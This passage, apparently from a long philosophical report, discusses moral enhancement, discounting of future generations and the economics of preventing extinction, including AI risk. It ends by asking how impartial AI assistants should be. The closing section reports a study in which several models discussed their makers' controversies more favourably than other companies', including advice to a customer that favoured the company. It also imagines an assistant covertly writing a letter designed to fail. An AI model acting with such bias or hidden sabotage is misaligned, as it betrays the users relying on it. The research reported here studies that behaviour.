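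Testing Persson and Savulescu's claim that treatment must go together with reasoning would require four groups: one given the drug and a course in moral reasoning, one the drug and an unrelated course, one a placebo and the reasoning course, and one a placebo and the unrelated course. If combining the drug and the reasoning course added a fifth of a standard deviation to the sum of their separate effects, researchers would need about 3,140 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the extra effect, roughly seventeen times as many as took part in the refugee study.

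A treatment would count as widening concern if participants gave a larger share to strangers, including foreigners, gave more when more people were in need, and still did so a year later. A drug that worked only while people took it would not lastingly improve their character, but it could still improve their conduct, as a standing order to a charity does. They would only need to care enough about strangers, once the drug had worn off, to take the next pill.

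## Whether caring more about future generations is improvement

So far, everyone the woman could help with her 3,000 dollars is alive today. Suppose she could also use the money to seal a chemical waste dump that would otherwise leak in 500 years and blind thirty children. Most people would feel less for those children than for the thirty who need operations now. This looks like partiality, because impartial beneficence ignores when people live, but people give less weight to harms in the far future for several reasons, and some of them are compatible with caring about everyone equally.

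### Four kinds of short-sightedness

One is a bias toward one's own near future. Persson and Savulescu describe someone who is greatly relieved when a painful operation is postponed by a day, although the delay hardly makes it less likely. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* counts a preference as near-biased only if it remains when probability and value are held fixed. A woman who eats her cake now because somebody else might take it isn't near-biased unless she would still rather eat it now when it would be just as safe, and just as enjoyable, later.

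People also discount for uncertainty. The dump may never leak, or doctors may by then be able to cure the children. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate change, allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance each year that humanity dies out. At that rate, humanity has a 61 per cent chance of surviving the next 500 years. Such uncertainty lowers the good she can expect to do, but it doesn't make a future child matter less.

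A third reason is that later generations may be richer. An extra 100 dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one, whichever century they live in.

Someone with a pure time preference gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later, even when it is just as certain as an earlier one and the people receiving it are just as needy.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists separate these reasons with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

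r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, the lowest risk-free return that would make it worth giving up some consumption now for more later. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the rate at which the weight given to well-being falls with each year into the future. g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

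In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves compares the figures different economists have used. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who wanted slower cuts in emissions, set δ at 1 per cent, η at 2 and g at 2 per cent, which gives 5 per cent. A benefit worth $1 million in 100 years would justify spending about $249,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $7,600 at Nordhaus's.

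Most of this gap does not come from disagreement about impartiality. Only 0.9 of the 3.6 points between the two rates come from δ, and the rest come from different views about growth and how much less the rich gain from extra money. A French government report of 2005 set δ at zero and still arrived at a rate of 4 per cent for projects lasting less than thirty years. So a person can be fully impartial between generations but still spend little on the future if she expects future people to be rich. If she expects them to be poorer than we are, g is negative and the same formula gives a lower rate, which supports spending more.

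To see what δ does by itself, suppose it is 1 per cent a year. Since 1.01^500 is about 145, a life in 500 years then has 1/145 the weight of a life today. At this rate, the woman should save one child now rather than 144 children in 500 years, even if both rescues are certain to succeed. She already weights her family sixteen times as heavily as strangers, and this rate would make her weight a stranger today 145 times as heavily as an equally needy stranger in 2526.

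### Looking after one's own future

Someone who overcomes the bias toward her own near future goes to the dentist on time and saves for her old age. In an experiment by Hal Hershfield and colleagues (2011), volunteers who saw digitally aged versions of themselves put about $172 of a hypothetical $1,000 into retirement savings, compared with about $80 for those who saw their present selves. Those who saved more were looking after their own older selves, which is prudence. A person could lose this bias completely and care no more about strangers than before. She might even have less to give them, because she would be saving more.

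Persson and Savulescu think overcoming the bias toward the near future has moral as well as prudential uses. It may have some moral uses, since a thirty-year-old woman who cares about her life at seventy has a selfish reason to worry about the climate of the 2060s, though not about a leak in 2526.

It isn't settled that the bias is a fault. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021) explains that time neutralists consider any discounting for time irrational. But Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) points out that some utilitarians think people benefit from getting whatever they prefer, and impatience is a preference like any other. When one generation loses and another benefits, no one's preference about her own life could justify the loss. On this view, the woman has a better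 excuse for neglecting her own old age than for neglecting someone else's.

### The case against pure time preference

Sidgwick held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Derek Parfit argued that distance in time excuses harm no more than distance in space does. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later, that person has still hurt the child.

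Greaves adds several arguments, including one from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly happier in the next, while everyone else would fare the same either way. Yet if δ is positive, we may have to say that things would go worse if she lived later.

Discounting also raises a problem about the past. If a δ of 1 per cent a year applies to the past, a death in 1526 was 145 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If δ applies only to the future, people will make choices they can foresee regretting. Greaves imagines Ben, who discounts future pleasure by 60 per cent per day but counts past pleasure in full. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better, although he has learned nothing new and could have predicted this on Monday.

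Economists such as Kenneth Arrow reply that without pure time preference, people would be morally required to sacrifice too much. Arrow calculated that with δ at zero, people could have to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. But this objection concerns the size of the sacrifice. It can be met without assuming that a child's blindness matters less in 2526, either by using a higher η, which gives less weight to benefits for the rich, or by limiting what people are morally required to give up, as Scheffler's prerogative does.

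### Discounting for kinship

Most philosophers who reject pure time preference are thinking about how much people matter from a neutral standpoint. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, asks whether our relationships could justify such a preference. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that she has a higher moral status. Similarly, under what he calls discounting for kinship, we might care more about the next generation because they are our children, and less about each later generation because they are more distant relatives. This resembles the reply to Singer that a brother in Bengal is still a brother, since time, like distance, would matter only because it tends to go with weaker ties.

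Parfit had made two objections to the idea. One was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so we could not use them to discount such harm. Mogensen replies that most of us would find it much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto our own child than onto a stranger. Mogensen is right about the trolley, but the example shows only that we have an extra reason not to harm our own children, and we still have a strong reason not to poison other people's children.

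Parfit's other objection was that kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. We owe relatives extra concern beyond what we owe everybody, and only that extra concern fades over generations, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this. At 1.5 per cent a year, the rate he attributes to Nordhaus, someone living in 500 years would weigh 1/1,710 as much as one of us. Kinship could justify that only if we valued a living relative more than 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

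The woman's own weights set a much higher floor. She gives her child a weight of 0.8 and a stranger 0.05, so kinship adds 0.75. The table assumes that this bonus halves with each 25-year generation, and compares her descendants' resulting weights with their weights under a constant δ of 1 per cent.

| Years from now | Constant 1 per cent | Kinship bonus halves each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
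| 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

On these figures, kinship supports more discounting than the economists' method for a couple of centuries, and far less after that. At the constant rate, her own descendant 500 years from now would count about a ninth as much as a stranger does today.

If she is related to none of the children, kinship also gives her no reason to prefer today's thirty to the thirty in 2526. Mogensen notes that many people in rich countries are in this position when they choose between fighting poverty abroad now and slowing climate change, whose worst effects will fall on poor countries. For them, the appropriate δ in that choice seems to be zero.

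Mogensen tries to get round this by asking what humanity as a whole should do. Suppose two mothers each have a child who is drowning, along with an unrelated third child, and they can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Together they have most reason to save their own two children, although neither mother has any reason to prefer the other's child to the third. Likewise, people alive now might together have a reason to put the next generation first, since each of its members is the child of someone alive now. But he concedes that this cannot justify steeper discounting, because our duties to our descendants should not depend on whether we happen to have found human beings on another planet.

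He thinks morality requires only a little partiality between relatives but permits much more. A father may buy his daughter an expensive present, but he may also buy her a cheap one and donate the difference. If this is right, a woman who comes to discount her descendants less was not making a mistake before, and is now making less use of a permission, like the woman who gives away her piano money.

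### Attachment to what will outlast us

Scheffler thinks we already care about future people more than we realise, and not mainly out of beneficence. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most of us would be horrified and that much of what we do would seem pointless; a cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to continue.

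Scheffler also considers a world, borrowed from a P. D. James novel, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, and there are no future people to suffer. He thinks people would still despair, and would mourn the end of humanity and of things they value, such as music, science and friendship. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) he argues that such attachments give us strong reasons to want people to survive and flourish after us.

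This concern for the future is not impartial. A pianist may long for somebody to be playing Schubert in 2526 because she loves Schubert. Scheffler's conjecture about how people would react would not apply to someone who valued nothing that could outlast her. It also seems better suited to explaining why there should be future people than how we should treat them. Schubert's music could survive in a world where a few families own pianos and everyone else goes hungry. The pianist would need to care about the hungry as well as the music to object on their behalf.

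### Whom the concern is for

Caring about future people also differs from caring about a brother because what we do now helps determine which people will exist. A climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Within a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy. If a bad policy leaves people in 2526 with lives that are hard but worth living, it has not made any of them worse off, since without it they would never have lived. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

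Few philosophers conclude that the policy is harmless in every sense that matters. But someone who sympathizes by picturing a victim and what he has lost may find no victim to picture. She needs to care that whoever lives in the future lives well, and making her more tender-hearted toward individuals might not make her care about that.

Someone who comes to care more about future generations also has to decide whether creating a happy person is a benefit. The philosopher Jan Narveson said we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he is right, greater concern for the future means wanting better lives for the people who will exist anyway. If he is wrong, it also means wanting more people to exist, which greatly strengthens the case for spending to prevent extinction. Two people could therefore care equally about the future and disagree about much of what they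 should do for it.

The answer also affects people alive now. Southan's *Summary* (2022) describes Mogensen's argument that, for utilitarians, any duty to help people who are badly off today seems to give way to duties to improve the long-term future. On that view, the thirty children who need operations could lose their claim on the woman's money, as her brother did.

### People who care about the far future

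In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked people online about their moral concern for others living at different times. Concern fell with distance in time, and it fell more steeply for people socially close to the participants than for strangers. We would expect this pattern if people discount for kinship, because only relatives receive extra concern that can shrink. People who could imagine the future more vividly also cared more about it, which fits Ramsey's remark about weak imagination, although caring may have led them to imagine it more vividly.

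In a related paper, *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike* (2024), Syropoulos, Law and Liane Young found that people who strongly endorse longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, also reported more concern for people alive today. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that caring more about future people means caring less about present ones. However, these are only questionnaire answers, and someone with $3,000 to give still has to choose between helping people now and helping future generations.

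### Trying to raise concern

Psychologists have tried to increase concern for the future by reminding people that they will leave something behind. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber (2015) asked some of their 312 American participants to write about how they wanted future generations to remember them. Straight after the task, these participants gave an environmental charity about a dollar more, out of a possible ten, than those who had not written anything. Wanting to be remembered well is partly concern for oneself, which matters a good deal if the aim is to improve people's motives and not just their conduct.

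A much larger test gave weaker results. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) compared eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter to a child close to them, who would read it as an adult. This raised support for climate policies by only 2.6 per cent, though no other method raised it more. None of the eleven made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for real trees, and some made them work less. The method that most increased policy support relied on love for a particular child, much as Mogensen and Scheffler might have predicted.

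In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed a different approach, Future Design, in which some people speak for those not yet born. Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues (2017) tested it with groups of three, playing one after another as successive generations. Each group could take more money or leave more for later groups. When one member had the job of representing later groups, 60 per cent of groups chose to leave more, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. But a person may argue for future people only because it is her job, as a lawyer does for a client, and stop when the job ends.

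The town of Yahaba tried the method in 2015. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined that they were living there in 2060. Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019) report that when the two groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the group imagining 2060. Saijo has reported that in interviews some months later, people from that group could still see things from a future resident's point of view. There was no comparison group, and people who take part in planning for 2060 may already have cared about the town's future. They were also imagining their own town, so the exercise may have made them care more about its future residents but not about strangers elsewhere.

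Changing the rules can sometimes protect future generations more than making people care more about them. In a game run by Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues (2014), five players drew on a common pool, which refilled for the next five only if they left at least half of it. When each player decided alone, a minority nearly always took too much for the pool to refill. When the players voted on how much to take and the median vote bound everyone, the pool usually survived. Most players were already willing to leave enough, and the vote restrained the rest without making anyone care more about the next group.

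## Whether preventing human extinction requires impartial concern

On one view, the only motive people need for preventing human extinction is the wish to stay alive. In Hauser and Rand's game, a binding vote protected later players without making anyone care more about them. Preventing extinction looks easier still, because the voters would be saving themselves. Persson and Savulescu, by contrast, think that human moral psychology is "unfit" to deal with existential threats because technology has outgrown our concern for others. They warn that if we do not try to enhance ourselves morally, we run a grave risk of undermining our own existence.

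### A hundred dollars each

Suppose a country of 330 million people could spend 33 billion dollars, or 100 dollars per citizen, to cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk that they all die. Economists value such a measure by finding out what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to avoid one chance in 10,000 of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. At that value the measure is worth 3.3 trillion dollars (330 million × 0.001 × 10 million), a hundred times what it costs.

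A citizen who cares only about herself should vote for a law that makes everyone pay for protection against extinction. But if there is no such law and somebody asks her to donate 100 dollars, her gift buys one part in 330 million of the protection the law would buy, assuming each dollar buys the same amount.

| | Cost to her | Gain to her | Gain to all citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that makes everyone pay | $100 | $10,000 | $3.3 trillion |
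| Her gift alone | $100 | $0.00003 | $10,000 |

If she is selfish, she will keep her money, because she gets the protection others pay for even if she contributes nothing. Everyone else can reason the same way, so the country may end up with no protection. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

A little concern for others is enough to change her mind. If she gives each fellow citizen a hundredth of the weight she gives herself, the 10,000 dollars of benefit is worth 100 dollars to her, and she breaks even. The woman in the earlier examples, who gives strangers a weight of 0.05, would value it at 500 dollars. She is far from impartial but still has a good reason to give, though she might find a better use for the money.

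### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people but not necessarily everyone. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for the three, they put the risk at at least 17 per cent over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

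They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, checks on nuclear programmes and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars, or 646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the discounted benefit, 517 billion dollars, exceeds the cost by itself. Per citizen, that is a benefit of nearly 1,600 dollars for a cost of about 1,200.

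Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, in which case the benefits would be more than five times the costs. With less cautious figures for the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were 0.05, the discounted benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail their most cautious test. The measures against pandemics have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8%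 would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

An impartial donor who counts only people alive today has less reason to pay for the package than a self-interested American. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If the cut were 0.5 points, the cost per life would be $16,000. GiveWell estimates that mosquito nets save a life for $5,500. Some items in the package must save lives for less than the package's average cost, but to justify choosing the package over nets, the donor would need to find those items or count future generations too.

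### Jones on the risk from AI

The economist Charles Jones gets larger figures for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

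In his model, one representative person decides how much to spend over ten years to reduce a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of them. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Spending anything is worthwhile only if, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. After discounting, the life a person will have left in ten years is worth about 120 years of her consumption, so W is 0.6 (120 × 1 per cent × ½). The product is 3 (0.5 × 10 × 0.6), and she should spend a lot. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and she should spend nothing.

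| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs and zero in 33 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raised the average to 18.4 per cent and reduced the share of runs at zero to 15 per cent. Concern for later people therefore justifies much more spending, but self-interest alone justified substantial spending in most runs.

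These results depend heavily on ξ, and Jones assumed its range because there is no record of how spending affects the risk of extinction. His model also has no free riders, because one person decides for everyone. The baseline figure is about $13,400 a year for each American, and a selfish American would not volunteer to pay any of it. Jones recognises a similar problem among the companies that build AI, whose decisions affect everybody else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

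### When the living might accept the risk

So far, self-interest has favoured more prevention. It can also favour taking a risk of extinction if the survivors would gain enough. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

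(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit falls to 33 per cent if success would add only 20 years of life.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk. In his fuller models, waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying of other causes. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the system itself to test. Longer waits are worthwhile if people are averse to gambling with their lives. The old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who are more likely to survive a delay.

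This conflicts with preventing extinction if, for example, waiting 20 years would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, an immediate launch gives a living person 1,120 expected years (0.8 × 1,400). Waiting gives her a 61 per cent chance of surviving until the launch, and about 780 expected years. She should prefer to launch now, even though waiting would halve the risk of extinction.

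Making her care more about other living people would not change this. A person who cared equally about all 8 billion of them would make the same calculation for the average person and also launch. To prefer the delay, she would have to care about people who may be born later, or about humanity's survival for its own sake. Those who agree with Narveson that we have no reason to make happy people may lack the first motive, but they could still have the attachments to music, science and friendship that Scheffler describes.

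Bostrom deliberately leaves such motives out. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that a judgment about the best timing, all things considered, would have to include other important factors. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's reasoning would make him more impatient than the average person, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

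The argument depends on the enormous gain from success, which is that people could expect to live to 1,400. Nuclear arsenals and engineered viruses offer no such gain, so Bostrom's calculation gives people alive today no reason to accept those risks.

### What self-interest leaves out

Suppose the 33 billion dollars would prevent a catastrophe in 2200 instead of one in the next few years. Each citizen would still pay 100 dollars, but everyone who paid would be dead before the catastrophe. A selfish voter should reject the law even if it would save everyone alive then.

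Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, large shelters in which a small group could survive a disaster and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few people alive today, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley want governments to include in these analyses what citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments, as US agencies have sometimes done. If Americans would pay an average of $5 each per year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

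They are hopeful that people can come to care about this. In one survey they cite, only 23 per cent of respondents thought extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. The figure was 50 per cent among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences. But the survey only recorded opinions, so it doesn't show whether respondents would give even 5 dollars to prevent extinction.

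Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to go much further. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice by the present one. A government that acted on this might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of the others. If an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of starting to spread and then a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, the total risk is 1 per cent. A measure that halves either chance removes 0.5 percentage points by itself, but only 0.25 if the other chance has already been halved.

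That is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk still amounts to about 20 million expected deaths among people alive today. Someone who counts future generations would add all the lives that would never begin.

A self-interested country would also ignore benefits to people elsewhere. If the measure cost 4 trillion dollars, such a country would reject it because it was worth only 3.3 trillion to its own citizens, even if it protected all 8 billion people on earth. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share such costs, and a selfish country would gain from an agreement. But countries can be free riders too, and no parliament can make them all pay. A country of 3.3 million people that bought the original 33-billion-dollar measure alone would spend 10,000 dollars per citizen for a benefit worth 10,000 dollars to each, so it would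 do better to wait for a larger country to act.

### People who want to cause destruction

All these calculations assume that people want to live. Persson and Savulescu worry about the few who would use weapons of mass destruction out of malice or derangement. They point out that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever get the chance to save as many. Nuclear weapons extended this power to "ultimate harm", making worthwhile life on earth impossible forever. Biological weapons could put mass killing within reach of small groups or even individuals. Killing from a distance also spares killers the sight of blood, which might otherwise have stopped them.

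Suppose a million people could make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one would use it that year is 63 per cent. If a treatment halved everyone's chance, the overall chance would fall only to 39 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the treatment would have to make each person a hundred times less likely to attack.

Making the average person kinder would therefore do little to prevent extinction. Moral enhancement would have to reach the most dangerous people, who are unlikely to volunteer for it. Persson and Savulescu do not rule out imposing it without consent, particularly on children, but even a compulsory programme might miss someone capable of causing extinction. People who have no wish to kill anyone also do not need impartial concern for strangers to refrain from killing.

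Threats of punishment will not deter an attacker who is willing to die. But self-interest gives other people strong reason to pay for secure laboratories, early detection and protective equipment. These measures can reduce the damage without changing anyone's motives, though they may not stop every attack.

### Whether voters would pass the law

Persson and Savulescu object to relying on laws because voters who care little about others will not elect governments to pass them. This objection is persuasive about foreign aid, where the voter pays and someone else benefits. It would also apply to the catastrophe in 2200. Persson and Savulescu add that cooperation with future people is impossible even in principle, since they can give us nothing in return. But the objection does not apply to the 100-dollar law, because the voter is buying 10,000 dollars' worth of safety for herself. If she votes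 against it, she may have failed to understand the risk or may care too little about her own future, and stronger altruism would not correct either mistake.

A selfish voter does have an excuse for failing to understand the risk. Suppose there is one chance in 10 million that her vote decides whether the law passes. Her net gain from the law is 9,900 dollars, so voting the right way is worth about a tenth of a cent to her, and she has no selfish reason to spend an evening reading about pandemics. The same vote is worth about 327,000 dollars to the country. If she gave her fellow citizens' interests only 0.05 times the weight she gives her own, she would value the vote at more than 16,000 dollars and might well read the report.

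Campaigning for the law takes far more effort than reading about it. Shulman and Thornley say that many people would benefit from a safer world but few have a self-interested reason to work for one, and that politicians have little incentive to address a danger most voters have never considered. They expect this work to fall to people who are willing to make sacrifices for others, especially those who care about the long-term future. A company that makes protective equipment might also lobby for larger stockpiles, but nobody stands to make much money from a treaty on biological weapons.

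Persson and Savulescu are therefore right that someone has to care about other people before such a law is likely to pass. But a fairly small group of campaigners could be enough, and they would not have to be impartial. Someone who wanted only to protect her own children and country would campaign for the same law, provided she cared enough to give up her evenings for it.

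## How impartial an AI system should be

Suppose the woman's brother is two months behind on his rent and asks an AI assistant to write to his landlord asking for more time. The landlord then asks the same assistant to write a firm reply.

People who want the assistant to be impartial may mean that it should help both men equally well, whatever their politics or wealth. Or they may mean that it should give equal weight to everyone affected, including a homeless family who could move into the flat if the brother left. Others want it to be loyal to whichever man it is serving.

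An assistant can be both loyal and even-handed, since it can argue the brother's case in one conversation and the landlord's in another. It is much harder for an assistant to be loyal while giving everyone's interests equal weight. If the homeless family needed the flat more than the brother did, such an assistant might write him a letter designed to fail.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Two large AI companies have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, though both admit that the models do not always comply. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes the people its model Claude acts for from those whose interests it should only consider. Claude acts for Anthropic, the businesses that build products with it, and users. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. So if Claude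 negotiated with the landlord directly, it could keep quiet about the brother's savings but should not claim that he had none.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on OpenAI's models, then those of users. OpenAI's rules against harm still protect the landlord, although he has no authority in the brother's conversation.

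Anthropic and OpenAI also ask their models to be even-handed. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's wish that people across the political spectrum rightly see Claude as fair, and OpenAI's rule that the assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by leaving out certain viewpoints.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what a user can get when it could harm others. OpenAI has fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, covering conduct that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions too, but usually wants Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they consented. Claude should refuse serious help with making a biological weapon even when the user is probably a vaccine researcher, because the few such users who are not researchers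 could kill many people.

Protecting strangers from harm demands much less than giving their good equal weight. If a woman wants advice on buying a piano, an assistant that weighed everyone's good equally would have to argue for spending the money on thirty eye operations instead. An assistant that only had to avoid causing harm could help her choose a piano.

Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect others. A contractor does not tell clients to fund famine relief instead of a new kitchen. The comparison suggests that Claude need not give everyone's interests equal weight, even though Anthropic also says, in language that sounds like equal weight, that Claude must try to act in the most beneficial way when users' wishes conflict with other people's well-being.

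### Language models and the Oxford scale

To see how language models respond to statements about impartiality, Marraffini and colleagues gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to fifteen models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Because a model's answers can change with the wording and order of the options, they wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They put each of the nine statements to each model ten times in every version, which gave 540 answers per model. The table shows average scores out of 7 for eight of the models and for the lay people in the original study.

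| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Fourteen models answered the beneficence statements consistently enough to score. Ten scored significantly higher than lay people and two scored lower. Eleven answered consistently about instrumental harm, and nine of those approved of it less than lay people did. Larger models tended to be closer to lay people on beneficence. The researchers also had GPT-4 write new statements, which experts in utilitarianism helped to correct and cut down to 90. Nine of the models gave similar answers to these.

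Many of the models therefore gave answers that endorsed helping strangers but rejected harm for the greater good, a combination more like that of kidney donors than of utilitarian philosophers. But all fifteen models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are poor evidence about the assistants people use now.

A model's score may also be weak evidence of how it behaves. Most of the beneficence statements are about personal sacrifices, such as giving up a kidney. A language model can't make such sacrifices, so its agreement can only be a view about what people should do. None of the statements concerns treating users alike, so a model could score 7 and still write better letters for landlords than for tenants.

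A model's moral opinions can change after it discusses a dilemma with copies of itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Two or three copies of the same model discussed moral dilemmas for six rounds, then privately rated how acceptable the harmful act was. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, all six models were more accepting after discussion than when they judged alone, though GPT-4.1 showed this change only in groups of three. Overall, discussion multiplied the odds of a more accepting rating by about 1.8. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

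Groups of people also become more accepting of such harm, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that groups of models instead became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial, with some more willing to benefit strangers over familiar people. These were only ratings of stories. But companies increasingly have several copies of a model work together, and a developer who tested only one copy could miss such a change.

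### Whom models favour in practice

In a preregistered study, Finke and Casper tested whether AI models are partial to the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about the stories, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers found no evidence of this favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

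On their measure, a score of 1 would mean that a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The xAI models scored 0.15. A reader would be unlikely to notice a bias of that size in one conversation, though some answers were striking. Given a story about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and asked what to do about it, Claude Opus 4.7 advised changing nothing significant. (The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favourable.)

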